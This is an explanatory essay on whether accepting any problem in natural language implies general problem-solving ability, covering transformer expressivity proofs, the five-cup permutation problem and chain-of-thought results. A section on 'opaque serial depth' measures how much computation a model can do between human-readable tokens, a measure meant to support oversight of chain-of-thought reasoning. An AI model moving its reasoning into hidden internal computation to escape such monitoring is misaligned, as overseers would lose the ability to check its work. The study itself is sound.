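# Does accepting any problem in natural language imply general problem-solving ability?

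## What it means to accept a problem and what it means to solve it

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and continues it. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, which are billions of numbers set by training. Training first adjusts them until the program predicts human writing well, then adjusts them again until it answers requests usefully. Older programs accept one kind of input, such as chess positions for a chess program or figures in boxes for a tax program, while a language model accepts whatever someone types. A system has *input universality* if it accepts any problem that a person can state in words, whether or not it can solve them.

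A system that accepts every problem and answers many of them well looks like a general problem-solver, and some commentators and laws treat command of language as a sign of generality. Whether that inference is sound depends on what "can solve" means. Besides acceptance, the phrase can mean at least four things: that some setting of the model's weights would solve the problem, that training found such a setting, that a user can get the trained model to apply what it learned, or that the model dependably gives right answers within a given amount of time and money. Any of these can be true without the next being true.

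### Machines that accept and machines that solve

A program that prints "42" in reply to every message has full input universality, because it accepts messages in any format or language. But it is wrong about nearly every question whose answer isn't 42. A pocket calculator accepts only digits and a few operations, so a user can't enter a question about history or even an arithmetic word problem. It does, however, correctly multiply any two numbers that fit its display.

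In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe an imaginary model, UNIFORM, that is similar to the "42" program. UNIFORM accepts any text and replies with word fragments drawn at random, all equally likely. It therefore has some tiny chance of matching any good answer that a real language model has ever given to the same question. Yet UNIFORM has very few abilities. Harding and Sharadin conclude that having an ability requires success across a range of cases, and that a single success is little evidence of it.

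A universal Turing machine provides another way to distinguish accepting a problem from solving it. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, consists of a finite table of rules and an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At each step, the rule for the machine's current state and the symbol under its reading head determines which symbol it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists generally accept, every mechanical procedure can be carried out by some Turing machine. A *universal* machine can simulate any other Turing machine when its tape contains a coded description of that machine and the machine's input.

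Such a machine can be tiny. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) builds on one with 15 states and 2 symbols, which needs at most thirty rules. With enough tape and time, it can compute anything a laptop can, but its rules don't interpret English. Someone could encode an English question in its two symbols and put it on the tape. The machine would then accept the question in a thin sense, but the run that followed would have nothing to do with the question's meaning.

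Lewandowski and colleagues call the missing property *programmability*, the ease of finding an input that gets a system to do a given computation. They show that even language models with random weights can carry out universal computation, provided that a separately trained codebook translates the symbols going in and coming out. On their account, training on text adds no computational power but makes that power accessible through words. The result depends partly on the codebook, which was fitted until all 1,857 rules came out right. Still, a system can have great computing power without being able to use a question in English, as the untrained model does, or accept the question with almost no computing power, as the "42" program does.

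### How many problems there are

"Any problem in natural language" can only mean any problem that natural language can describe. In computer science, a problem is a function that assigns a right answer to every possible input. For example, "Is this number prime?" assigns yes or no to every whole number. A description of a problem is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so all such strings can be listed, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. Removing the strings that do not describe a yes-or-no problem about whole numbers leaves a list of problems, *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on.

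We can now define a new problem *g*. For each number *k*, *g*(*k*) is "no" if *f*ₖ(*k*) is "yes", and "yes" otherwise. Since *g* differs from every *f*ₖ at input *k*, it is not on the list, and no string in the language describes it. The definition just given is not a counterexample, because it relies on a complete account of which strings describe which problems, and no language contains such an account of itself. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, and a richer language only changes which problems are missing. The describable problems fit in a list and the full collection is too large for any list, so in that sense most problems have no finite description in any language.

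Even for small inputs, there are far more problems than short descriptions. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits. A yes-or-no problem about them assigns an answer to each string, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such problems. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so at most one problem in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million, has a description at least 25 bits shorter than the 1,024-bit list of its answers.

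The existence of problems with no description is a weaker objection to the generality of language models than it seems, because nobody can pose such a problem. It does show that input universality covers only problems that can be stated in words, and no algorithm can solve some of those. In the 1920s David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that determines whether any given mathematical statement is provable. Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, yet a language model still accepts the problem as input.

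### The cup problem

An example helps distinguish the properties. Five cups labelled A to E stand in a row. Someone makes *n* swaps, each time exchanging two cups and naming their positions. What is the final order of the cups?

If five cups start in the order ABCDE, swapping the first with the fifth gives EBCDA, and then swapping the first with the second gives BECDA. Making the same two swaps in the other order gives EACDB. Because the order matters, counting how often each swap occurred doesn't give the answer. A person with five cups or a pencil can solve the problem by carrying out the swaps one at a time, however many there are.

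The shell game is a simpler task of this kind. *MET-Bench* (2025), a set of tests of how well models track objects, includes the classic form, with three cups, one ball and a question about where the ball is. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses five items: an apple, a banana, a cat, a dog and a hat trade places. Mathematicians write S₅ for the set of all 120 rearrangements of five things. They call the task of working out the combined effect of a sequence of these rearrangements the *word problem* of S₅, where "word" means a sequence.

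The problem uses five objects because, with five or more, it is as hard as any in a family of tasks that involve keeping track of a changing state. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that this is because every other task in the family can be converted into it. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show that one such task, following a chess game from its written moves, contains the five-object problem. If a standard conjecture holds, the five-object problem is beyond a language model that must answer immediately.

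In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) poses a problem in prose. Five people each have a room, a numbered list in Korean reports which pairs swapped rooms, and the task is to work out who ends up where. Two of Lee's baselines are equivalent to the "42" program and the calculator. The first answers "nobody moved" for every document, and it was exactly right on one of the five documents with 1,000 swaps because everyone happened to end up back where they started. The second uses a pattern-matching script to pick the two names out of each line and a few lines of code to carry out the swaps. It solved all fifteen documents, taking about a quarter of a millisecond at 1,000 swaps, but it cannot handle sentences worded any other way.

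### The five properties

A system needs almost no ability to *accept* the cup problem, as the "42" program shows. But real language models can't accept every version of it. Each has a context window, the maximum length of text it can take in, and a long enough list of swaps won't fit.

*Expressivity* is the set of problems that some setting of a model's weights could solve. Theorists use "solve" strictly. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026), a type of model solves a problem only if a single model of that type is right on every input. If no setting of the weights solves the cup problem, no amount of training will make a model of that design solve it in this sense, but if some setting does, that tells us little about any actual model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the best-known positive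 theorems establish that suitable weights exist for a wide range of tasks, but leave open why training should find them.

Whether a model has *learned* to solve the problem depends on the weights that training actually found, and correct answers alone are not enough to establish it. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model replies 57, which is correct, but the reply is no evidence that it can add. A model that has memorised the test questions can also answer correctly without being able to solve the problem. Harding and Sharadin propose varying the question to check that the answer changes when something relevant changes and stays the same when something irrelevant does. The cup problem suits this test well, because replacing any one swap in the list with a different swap always changes the final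 order, while calling the cups mugs never does. Another check is *length generalisation*, success on longer instances than those seen in training, which a model cannot achieve just by recalling memorised cases.

*Elicitation* covers the prompts, tools, step budgets and further training that people use to bring out what a model can do. It can change performance greatly. Lee gave a model with 27 billion weights two successive rearrangements of five items and asked for the result. With the same weights, the model was right in 3 cases out of 100 when it answered at once and in 96 when it wrote out intermediate steps. Harding and Sharadin would count this as one model under two sets of background conditions, since they identify a model with its weights and architecture and treat prompts and sampling methods as circumstances. On their definition, a model has an ability if there is some set of conditions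 under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task, so a failure under poor conditions is little evidence that the model lacks the ability.

The main weakness of any such definition is the word "some". Lewandowski and colleagues infer from universality that for every computable behaviour there is a prompt that produces it. They may be right, but if a prompt spells out each step of the solution, its writer has solved the problem and the model only carries out the steps. The proviso about attempts rules out a user who dictates "57", but it sets no limit on other kinds of help. A claim that a model "can" do something after elicitation is therefore only as informative as its account of what the prompter supplied.

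The last property is *reliable success within a budget*. A solver that carries out each swap correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors, completes 1,000 swaps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time. A limited budget can also prevent success. In Lee's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved all five documents with 1,000 swaps, using a median of 27,661 tokens of reasoning, while Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B reached its output limit of 32,768 tokens on every one and gave no final answer. Five documents is a small sample, and Lee works for a company and was comparing his own method with unaided reasoning, so a difference of one or two documents between models means little. A difference of five is less likely to be chance, but the test doesn't show how Nemotron would have done with a higher limit. How much reliability is enough depends on the use. Harding and Sharadin point out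 that for some harmful abilities, a single success may be cause for concern.

### Tokens, layers and written steps

What a language model can compute depends on how it is built, and nearly all current ones are *transformers*, a design from 2017. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved about the design. A transformer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*.

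Each layer first applies *attention*, which moves information between positions. For every position *i*, the layer computes a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ by multiplying the position's vector by three matrices of weights. The score of position *j* for position *i* is the dot product of *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ, divided by a constant. The layer raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives shares that add up to one. Position *i* then receives the average of the values *v*ⱼ, weighted by these shares. In models that generate text, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. After attention, the layer applies the same small calculation to each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token.

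One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*, and it produces one token. The designers fix the number of layers when they build the model. A longer question adds positions and therefore parallel computation, but each forward pass still goes through the same number of layers in sequence, whether the question involves ten swaps or ten thousand.

To produce more than one token, the program appends each new token to the text and runs again. If *F*(*w*) is the token that the model produces for the text *w*, the second token is *F*(*w′*), where *w′* is *w* with *F*(*w*) appended, and so on. The model can therefore produce a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that it generates and then uses as input before it answers. On the cup problem, the chain might give the order of the cups after each swap. Each token adds another forward pass, so the amount of step-by-step work can grow with the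 size of the problem.

### Problems that grow

Theorists describe a problem's difficulty by how the work grows with the input size *n*. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) defines a task as a family of problems, one for each size, with a single finite description, and asks whether one transformer of fixed size can solve them all. A large enough table of stored answers can solve any problem of fixed size, so only an unbounded *n* can distinguish a general method from memorized answers. For the cups, with ten possible pairs at each swap, the table has 100 rows for two swaps and a hundred billion billion for twenty. The theory also considers the *worst case*, in which a problem counts as solved only if every input gets the right answer. A problem that is hard in this sense may still be easy on most of the inputs people meet.

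Theorists usually measure the computational power of transformers by comparing them to *circuits*, which are networks of simple gates without loops. Each gate combines input bits or the outputs of earlier gates, and the last gate gives the answer. A circuit's *size* is its number of gates. Its *depth* is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the time the circuit takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs arrive. Each circuit handles only one input length, so theorists use a family of circuits, with one for each length *n*. The comparison suits transformers because a forward pass also does a lot of work in parallel and takes only a fixed number of sequential steps.

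Three classes of problems matter most. *TC0* contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length *n*. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and all but NOT can take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to *AC0*, whose circuits cannot compute majority. Despite the fixed depth, TC0 includes sorting and the multiplication of numbers of any length.

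*NC1* allows only gates with at most two inputs, but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of *n*. The extra depth is enough to solve the cup problem. A circuit can combine the first swap with the second into one rearrangement, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. A thousand swaps become 500 rearrangements, then 250, then 125, and after ten rounds a single rearrangement remains, which gives the final order. Doubling the number of swaps adds one round. NC1 contains everything in TC0, and most theorists believe it contains more.

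*P*, the largest of the three, contains the problems that an ordinary computer solves in a polynomial number of steps. One example is computing the output of an arbitrary circuit for a given input, which a computer can do gate by gate. Nobody knows whether circuits of logarithmic depth can do the same. As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta list even whether TC0 equals P as an open question, so many results about the limits of transformers assume that TC0 is not equal to NC1. A problem is *inherently serial* if no fixed-depth circuit family of polynomial size solves it on every input.

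A circuit's depth sets in advance how long its computation takes, whereas a Turing machine runs until it halts, writing intermediate results on its tape. A system is *Turing complete* if it can carry out any algorithm, given unlimited time and memory. A single forward pass of a language model has a preset depth, like a circuit. When the model writes a chain of thought, the growing text can serve as a tape.

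## Proofs about a model that must answer in one pass

A model that answers the cup problem immediately must work out the order of the cups in a single forward pass, however many swaps the question lists. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that every problem a transformer can solve in one pass lies in TC0, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. The theorem covers every setting of the weights, so training cannot remove this limit.

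The proof assumes that, for an input of *n* tokens, the vector at each position fits into O(log *n*) bits, which means at most *c* log *n* bits for some constant *c*. Identifying one position takes about log₂ *n* bits, which is 10 bits for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million. A vector therefore has room to identify a few other positions but not to hold a copy of a long input. Real models store each number in a fixed 16 or 32 bits, which is an even stricter limit on long enough inputs. Earlier proofs that transformers are Turing complete relied on unlimited precision, which lets a single number hold any amount of text, but no hardware can store such numbers.

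### Why one pass fits into a shallow circuit

The proof uses the fact that a circuit can store a complete table of answers for a short input. Twenty bits have about a million possible values, and in general *c* log *n* bits have *n*ᶜ. The circuit first negates the input bits. It then has one AND gate for each possible input, which outputs 1 only when that input is present. For each bit of the answer, an OR gate combines the AND gates for the inputs that should make that bit 1. The table therefore takes three levels and a polynomial number of gates, however complicated the function is.

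Merrill and Sabharwal build the circuit for one transformer layer in five steps:

1. For every pair of positions *i* and *j*, a table takes the two vectors and gives the unnormalised attention weight of *j* for *i*. This adds 3 levels.
2. For every position *i*, an adder sums its *n* weights. Call the adder's depth *D*.
3. For every pair, a table divides the weight by the total and multiplies the result by the vector at *j*. This adds 3 levels.
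4. For every position, an adder sums the *n* products, which adds another *D* levels.
5. For every position, a table applies the rest of the layer to that sum and to the position's own vector. This adds 3 levels.

A layer therefore takes 9 + 2*D* levels. Turning the tokens into their first vectors adds 3 more, so a model with *L* layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2*D*)*L*. This depth does not depend on the input length *n*. If the input becomes ten times longer, the circuit has ten times as many positions, a hundred times as many pairs and larger tables, but it processes all of these in parallel. Only the adders need majority gates, which let a circuit add *n* short numbers in a depth that does not depend on *n*. AC0 circuits lack these gates and cannot do this, because the sum of *n* bits determines whether most of them are 1, which AC0 circuits cannot compute.

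The proof treats the attention score and the calculation that follows it as arbitrary functions of short inputs, so it covers many variants of the transformer. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), reports the same ceiling for models that use rotary embeddings, a common way of marking positions. Fixed depth lets hardware process all the positions of a training text at once, which makes training at huge scale practical. Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that any equally parallel design has a similar ceiling, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff. They also say the restriction might help learning by narrowing the range of solutions, though they have no evidence for it.

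In the same paper, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that takes a written description of a fixed-depth threshold circuit and an input, and returns the circuit's output in one pass. (Threshold gates, which check whether at least or at most *k* inputs are 1, give the same class as majority gates.) One set of weights can therefore follow instructions for many problems, as long as the instructions describe a shallow circuit. A user can also type in a description of a deep circuit, but evaluating circuits of unlimited depth is as hard as any problem in P. So if TC0 is smaller than P, the model accepts some instructions that it cannot carry out in one pass.

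### Why five cups are too many

If one fixed-depth model could solve the cup problem for any number of swaps, the problem would be in TC0. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the word problem of S₅ is *complete* for NC1, meaning that it is in NC1 and that shallow circuits can convert every other problem in NC1 into it. All of NC1 would therefore be in TC0, making the two classes equal, but most theorists believe they are different.

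Barrington's conversion represents logical operations as shuffles of five cups. One particular cycle of the five cups stands for "true", and leaving the cups alone stands for "false". To compute "*x* and *y*", the conversion uses two cycles, *a* and *b*. It makes move *a* if *x* is true, makes move *b* if *y* is true, undoes *a* if *x* is true, and undoes *b* if *y* is true. If *x* is false, only *b* and its reversal can remain, and they cancel, as do *a* and its reversal if *y* is false. If both are true, the moves do not cancel, because order matters, and with a suitable choice of *a* and *b* they combine into another five-cup cycle, which stands for "true". Negation takes one extra fixed move, and relabelling the cups turns any five-cup cycle into any other.

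These constructions nest, so a whole circuit becomes one list of moves. Each level of AND gates multiplies the number of moves by four, so a circuit of depth log₂ *n* becomes roughly *n*² moves. The moves can all be swaps because, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* points out, swaps can produce any rearrangement. A five-cup cycle takes four swaps, and making the same swap four times returns the cups to their original positions.

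The conversion needs at least five cups because, as *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) explains, the group of rearrangements of *n* objects is "unsolvable" only when *n* is five or more. In a solvable group, the four-move construction has no effect once it is nested deeply enough. With three or four cups, three levels of nesting are always enough to put every cup back where it started, so the conversion fails.

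### Limits that need no conjecture

The argument about five cups depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, which nobody has proved. Theorists have proved limits for some models and tasks without that assumption. An early example is Michael Hahn's 2020 proof that transformers with *hard attention* cannot determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, or whether nested brackets match. In hard attention, each position takes information only from the highest-scoring position instead of averaging over many. Neither limit carries over to real language models. Chen, Peng and Wu point out in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) that two layers with ordinary attention can solve both problems.

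Chen and colleagues proved the first unconditional limit for transformers with several layers and ordinary attention, where each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, as in current language models. Their task is *function composition*, which means looking up an entry in one table and using it to look up an entry in the next. For example, if one table lists each employee's manager and another lists each employee's mentor, answering "Who is the mentor of Ada's manager?" requires composing two functions.

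*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) had already proved a limit for a single layer. If the layer has *H* attention heads (separate copies of the attention step that run in parallel), vectors of *d* numbers and *p* bits per number, it cannot compose two functions on *n* items when *H*(*d* + 1)*p* is less than *n* log *n*. Writing out one such function as a table takes *n* log *n* bits. The final position cannot look up the right entry in the second table until it has read the first, and one round of attention brings it too few bits to cover every possibility. With 32 heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 16 bits per number, the limit applies to tables of about 5,400 entries or more.

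For *L* layers, Chen and colleagues use *L* functions. The input lists the functions' tables in reverse order, starting with the one needed last, and ends with the question. A position that holds part of a table comes before the question and cannot access it, so it cannot prepare the relevant entry in advance. Chen and colleagues show that some pairs of inputs deliver the same information to the final position after *L* layers but require different answers, so the model must get one of them wrong. This happens whenever *Hdp*, their measure of width, is at most *n* raised to the power 1/2⁴ᴸ. A model with one more layer can solve the task with a width that grows only as a power of log *n*.

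The proof allows the calculation at each position to be any function, so the limit comes only from how information moves between positions. The result depends on each position attending only to earlier ones. A transformer that attends in both directions needs only about log *L* layers for this task, and proving a comparable limit for such transformers would settle long-open questions about circuits.

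The width condition makes the theorem irrelevant to existing models. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision, *Hdp* is 65,536. For a model with just two layers, the theorem then applies only when the input has at least 65,536²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The theorem proves that a fixed number of layers can be one too few, but it does not identify any question of realistic length that a real model must get wrong.

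### How a fixed number of layers handles finite cases

A model with 32 layers could follow the cups through 32 swaps by using one layer for each swap. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies *shortcut solutions*, which need far fewer layers than the problem has steps. It proves that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of steps can simulate any machine with a finite number of states. For the cups, the layers combine the swaps in pairs, as the NC1 circuit does, so twenty rounds cover about a million swaps.

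Some machines have even shallower shortcuts. One layer can find out whether a string has an odd number of 1s by counting them all at once and checking whether the total is odd. Tracking three shuffled cups takes two counters. One records whether the number of swaps so far is odd, and the other adds up rotations, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on the first. Liu and colleagues proved that every solvable machine breaks down into counters and simple memory units, so a fixed number of layers can simulate it for any number of steps, although parts of the network may have to widen as the input grows. A model can therefore follow the ordinary shell game, with three cups, in a single pass at any length. With five cups, a fixed-depth shortcut exists only if TC0 equals NC1.

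Liu and colleagues also checked whether training finds shortcuts, using small transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 tasks of this kind, each with sequences of 100 steps. The training data covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so the models could not have succeeded by memorising them. On every task, including the one with five objects, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy. But training was unstable, and accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. On the odd-or-even task, accuracy also fell when the proportion of 1s changed, apparently because the model had learned to tell odd from even only for totals it had often seen.

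In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how the number of layers in a transformer limits the length of input it can handle. They analysed a transformer that repeats a block of layers about log *n* times, where *n* is the input length, and uses the same weights for every length. Such a transformer can recognise any *regular language*, which is a yes-or-no question about a text that a machine with a fixed number of states can answer in one reading from left to right. "Does cup A finish in first place?" is such a question. If the repeats are written out as separate layers in an ordinary model, 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for up to 440,000, because every four extra layers roughly double the maximum length.

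Widening the model is much less effective. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth model would need a width that grows faster than any power of the input length to recognize the harder regular languages. Writing out intermediate steps can also remove the limit, but only if the number of steps grows faster than log *n*.

The figures of 107 and 440,000 come from proofs that suitable weights exist, assuming a slightly idealised form of attention. A better construction might achieve higher figures with the same number of layers. The fixed-depth limit seems mild for this kind of problem, since few people will ever ask a model to follow 440,000 swaps without writing anything down.

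### How deep real models are

Counting layers is a crude way to measure depth, because each layer performs many operations in sequence and designers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a finer measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points where people can read its work. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens, so the measure is the depth of one forward pass.

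To calculate the depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind break the pass into simple gates. Each gate adds or multiplies two numbers, takes the larger or smaller of them, or applies a basic function to one number. The depth is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network. The circuit's size must be polynomial in the number of weights, which rules out a giant table of answers.

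Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit has one input, so it needs one multiplication and one replacement step. The depth is 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four inputs at the same time (1), adds the four products in pairs and then adds the two sums (2), and applies the replacement step (1). The depth is 4.
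- The output multiplies four inputs (1) and adds the products (2). The depth is 3.

The total is 9. Adding *k* numbers takes about log₂ *k* levels here because these gates have at most two inputs, whereas TC0 gates can take any number of inputs. So by this measure, a longer text makes a forward pass slightly deeper.

For Gemma 3 1B, an open model from Google with about a billion weights, the calculation gives 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* levels for a text of *T* tokens. Only 4 of its 26 layers attend to the whole text, while the other 22 look back over at most 512 tokens. Doubling the text adds just 8 levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give these bounds for the Gemma 3 family, at the longest text each model accepts:

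| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Each figure is the depth of one circuit that computes the model's single pass. A shallower circuit may exist, and finding the shallowest is generally intractable. Gemma 3 1B cannot do a task in one pass if the task needs more than 4,490 levels in sequence, but it may or may not be able to do one that needs fewer.

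Such a bound rules out very little. Combining a thousand swaps takes ten rounds of a few operations each, a small fraction of 4,490. At Gemma 3 1B's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, log₂ *T* is 15, so the bound is about 300 times the logarithm of the input length, and no one has proved that circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve every problem in P. Showing that some everyday problem is too deep for this model would require proving that no circuit of depth 4,490 and reasonable size solves it, and no one has such a proof.

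A later refinement, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the results and replace a negative total with zero. These gates and somewhat more careful counting lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, although the model is unchanged. An absolute depth therefore means little without its list of permitted gates, and models can be compared safely only under the same definition.

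The refinement also defines which outputs count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, accept a model's outputs as a break in the hidden computation if training first taught the model to produce human-understandable material there and nobody has since added outputs that lack such meaning or modified the model to treat its outputs as another kind of data. Developers can apply this rule before they train a model. However, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if later training has made it unintelligible.

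For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, they estimate the depth as *L*(4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17), with both logarithms rounded up. No open model that reasons in written steps has a depth above 17,000 on their measure. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token, and they project that it will double only every three or four years. OpenAI does not publish the design of its models, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

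Two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3, are unusually deep for their number of layers. Most of DeepSeek's depth comes from repeatedly normalising just 16 numbers, which involves no learned weights and could hardly support hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3's extra depth comes from a different form of attention, and they consider it a modest but real concern. Depth could increase much more if a model were designed to feed its internal vectors back into itself instead of writing tokens. Over 1,000 such steps, its opaque serial depth would be 1,000 times that of a single pass.

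### Average cases, short inputs and trained weights

The TC0 theorem rules out a model that is right on every input of every length. A model that failed on one list of swaps in a billion would be consistent with the theorem, though nearly all users would find it perfect. For five cups, the limit also extends to typical cases. Any list of rearrangements can be disguised by adding a random rearrangement to the end of each item and undoing it at the start of the next. Every item in the disguised list is then completely random, but the answer differs from the original only by the last random rearrangement, which is easy to undo. A shallow circuit that got two thirds of random lists right could therefore be used to answer any list, by solving many disguised copies, undoing the last random rearrangement in each, and taking the most common answer. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth model gets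 two thirds of random lists right at every length. No similar argument is known for many other problems, which may be hard only on rare inputs.

The theorem also does not specify the length at which a model begins to fail. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their negative results apply only to large enough inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when *n* is small. Every real model has a context window, so it can receive only finitely many inputs, and some fixed-depth circuit can always solve a problem on a finite set of inputs. The 99 per cent accuracy that Liu and colleagues measured on 100 rearrangements of five objects is therefore compatible with the belief that no fixed-depth model can handle every length.

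Finally, a model with particular weights may fall far short of a limit that holds for all possible weights. One model that Lee tested usually failed to combine even two rearrangements when it had to answer immediately. The depth limit cannot explain that failure, because a few layers with suitable weights can combine two rearrangements.

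## Proofs about a model that may write out intermediate steps

A chain of thought lets a transformer perform more sequential steps than the depth of a single forward pass allows. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps.

### Recovering the tape from the text

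A Turing machine changes only one cell of its tape at each step, so the model does not have to copy out the whole tape. Each token records just the change: the state that the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction in which its head moves. The latest token therefore gives the current state. The model still has to find the symbol under the head, and Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it does so:

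1. It adds up all the head's moves so far, which gives the current cell.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was on that cell.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

Suppose the head starts on cell 0. The machine writes 1 and moves right, writes 0 and moves right, then writes 1 and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is now on cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when the machine wrote 0, so the current symbol is 0. A cell the head has never visited is blank. The question is on a separate tape, which the model reads from the prompt by matching positions. Once the model has the state and the symbol, the small calculation that follows attention looks up the machine's rule and produces the next token.

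The first two steps are difficult because attention computes averages instead of sums. After *i* tokens, the model can compute the head's position *h* only as *h*/*i*, so the same cell is represented by different numbers at different times. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length. The model forms the vector (*h*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*h*/*i*, −1/*i*), and rescaling it to length 1 cancels the factor 1/*i*. For two cells *q* and *k*, the dot product of the rescaled vectors is (*qk* + 1)/√((*q*² + 1)(*k*² + 1)), which equals 1 only if *q* = *k*. Attention can therefore use this dot product in its score to pick out the steps at the right cell, and a second term in the score favours the latest of them.

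For cells 3 and 4, the product is about 0.997, which is easy to tell from 1. For cells 1,000 and 1,001, it falls short of 1 by about five parts in ten trillion, and 32-bit arithmetic would round the difference away. The proof avoids this by letting the precision grow with the logarithm of the total length. It also assumes idealised attention that averages only over the highest-scoring positions, and a slightly modified normalisation step. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) later proved universality for ordinary attention, but for arbitrary inputs its proof needs a way of marking how far apart two positions are.

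### Cups and circuits, one step at a time

The cup problem needs no tape, because the model only has to track the current order of the cups. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that *n* + 1 written tokens are enough to recognize any regular language on inputs of length *n*. In the earlier two-swap example, the model writes EBCDA and then BECDA. At each step, one attention head fetches the next swap from the question, and the token just written gives the current order. The model then looks up the new order in a table of 1,200 entries, one for each combination of the 120 orders and 10 possible swaps. Each pass handles one swap, so the same few layers are enough for ten swaps or ten thousand.

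The proof uses a separate token for each possible order. A model that spells out the letters needs about five tokens per swap, or 5,000 for 1,000 swaps. That is less than a fifth of the median number of tokens that Claude Sonnet 5.5 used in Lee's tests.

Li, Liu and colleagues proved a version for circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). A transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes *T* tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. Each token is the value of one gate. The vector that marks each position also stores the type of the next gate and the location of its inputs. If a circuit computes "not *x*, and *y*", the model first writes the value of "not *x*", then reads that token and *y* and writes the final answer. A deep circuit needs no more layers than a shallow one, because the model can read any earlier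 result from the text.

This theorem allows different weights for each input length. If the answer to a yes-or-no problem depends only on the length of the input, the weights for each length can store the answer, so the theorem covers even some problems that no algorithm can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal use one model for all lengths, which is closer to how people use language models.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without writing out intermediate steps, the models mostly stayed near 20 per cent accuracy, the same as random guessing among five objects. Models that wrote out the partial results did far better. Part of the gain came from reading those results back as input, since models that had to predict the same results during training but could not read them back did worse. Liu and colleagues reported near-perfect scores on a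 similar task without intermediate steps, but those scores were the best of many training runs.

### How power grows with the number of steps

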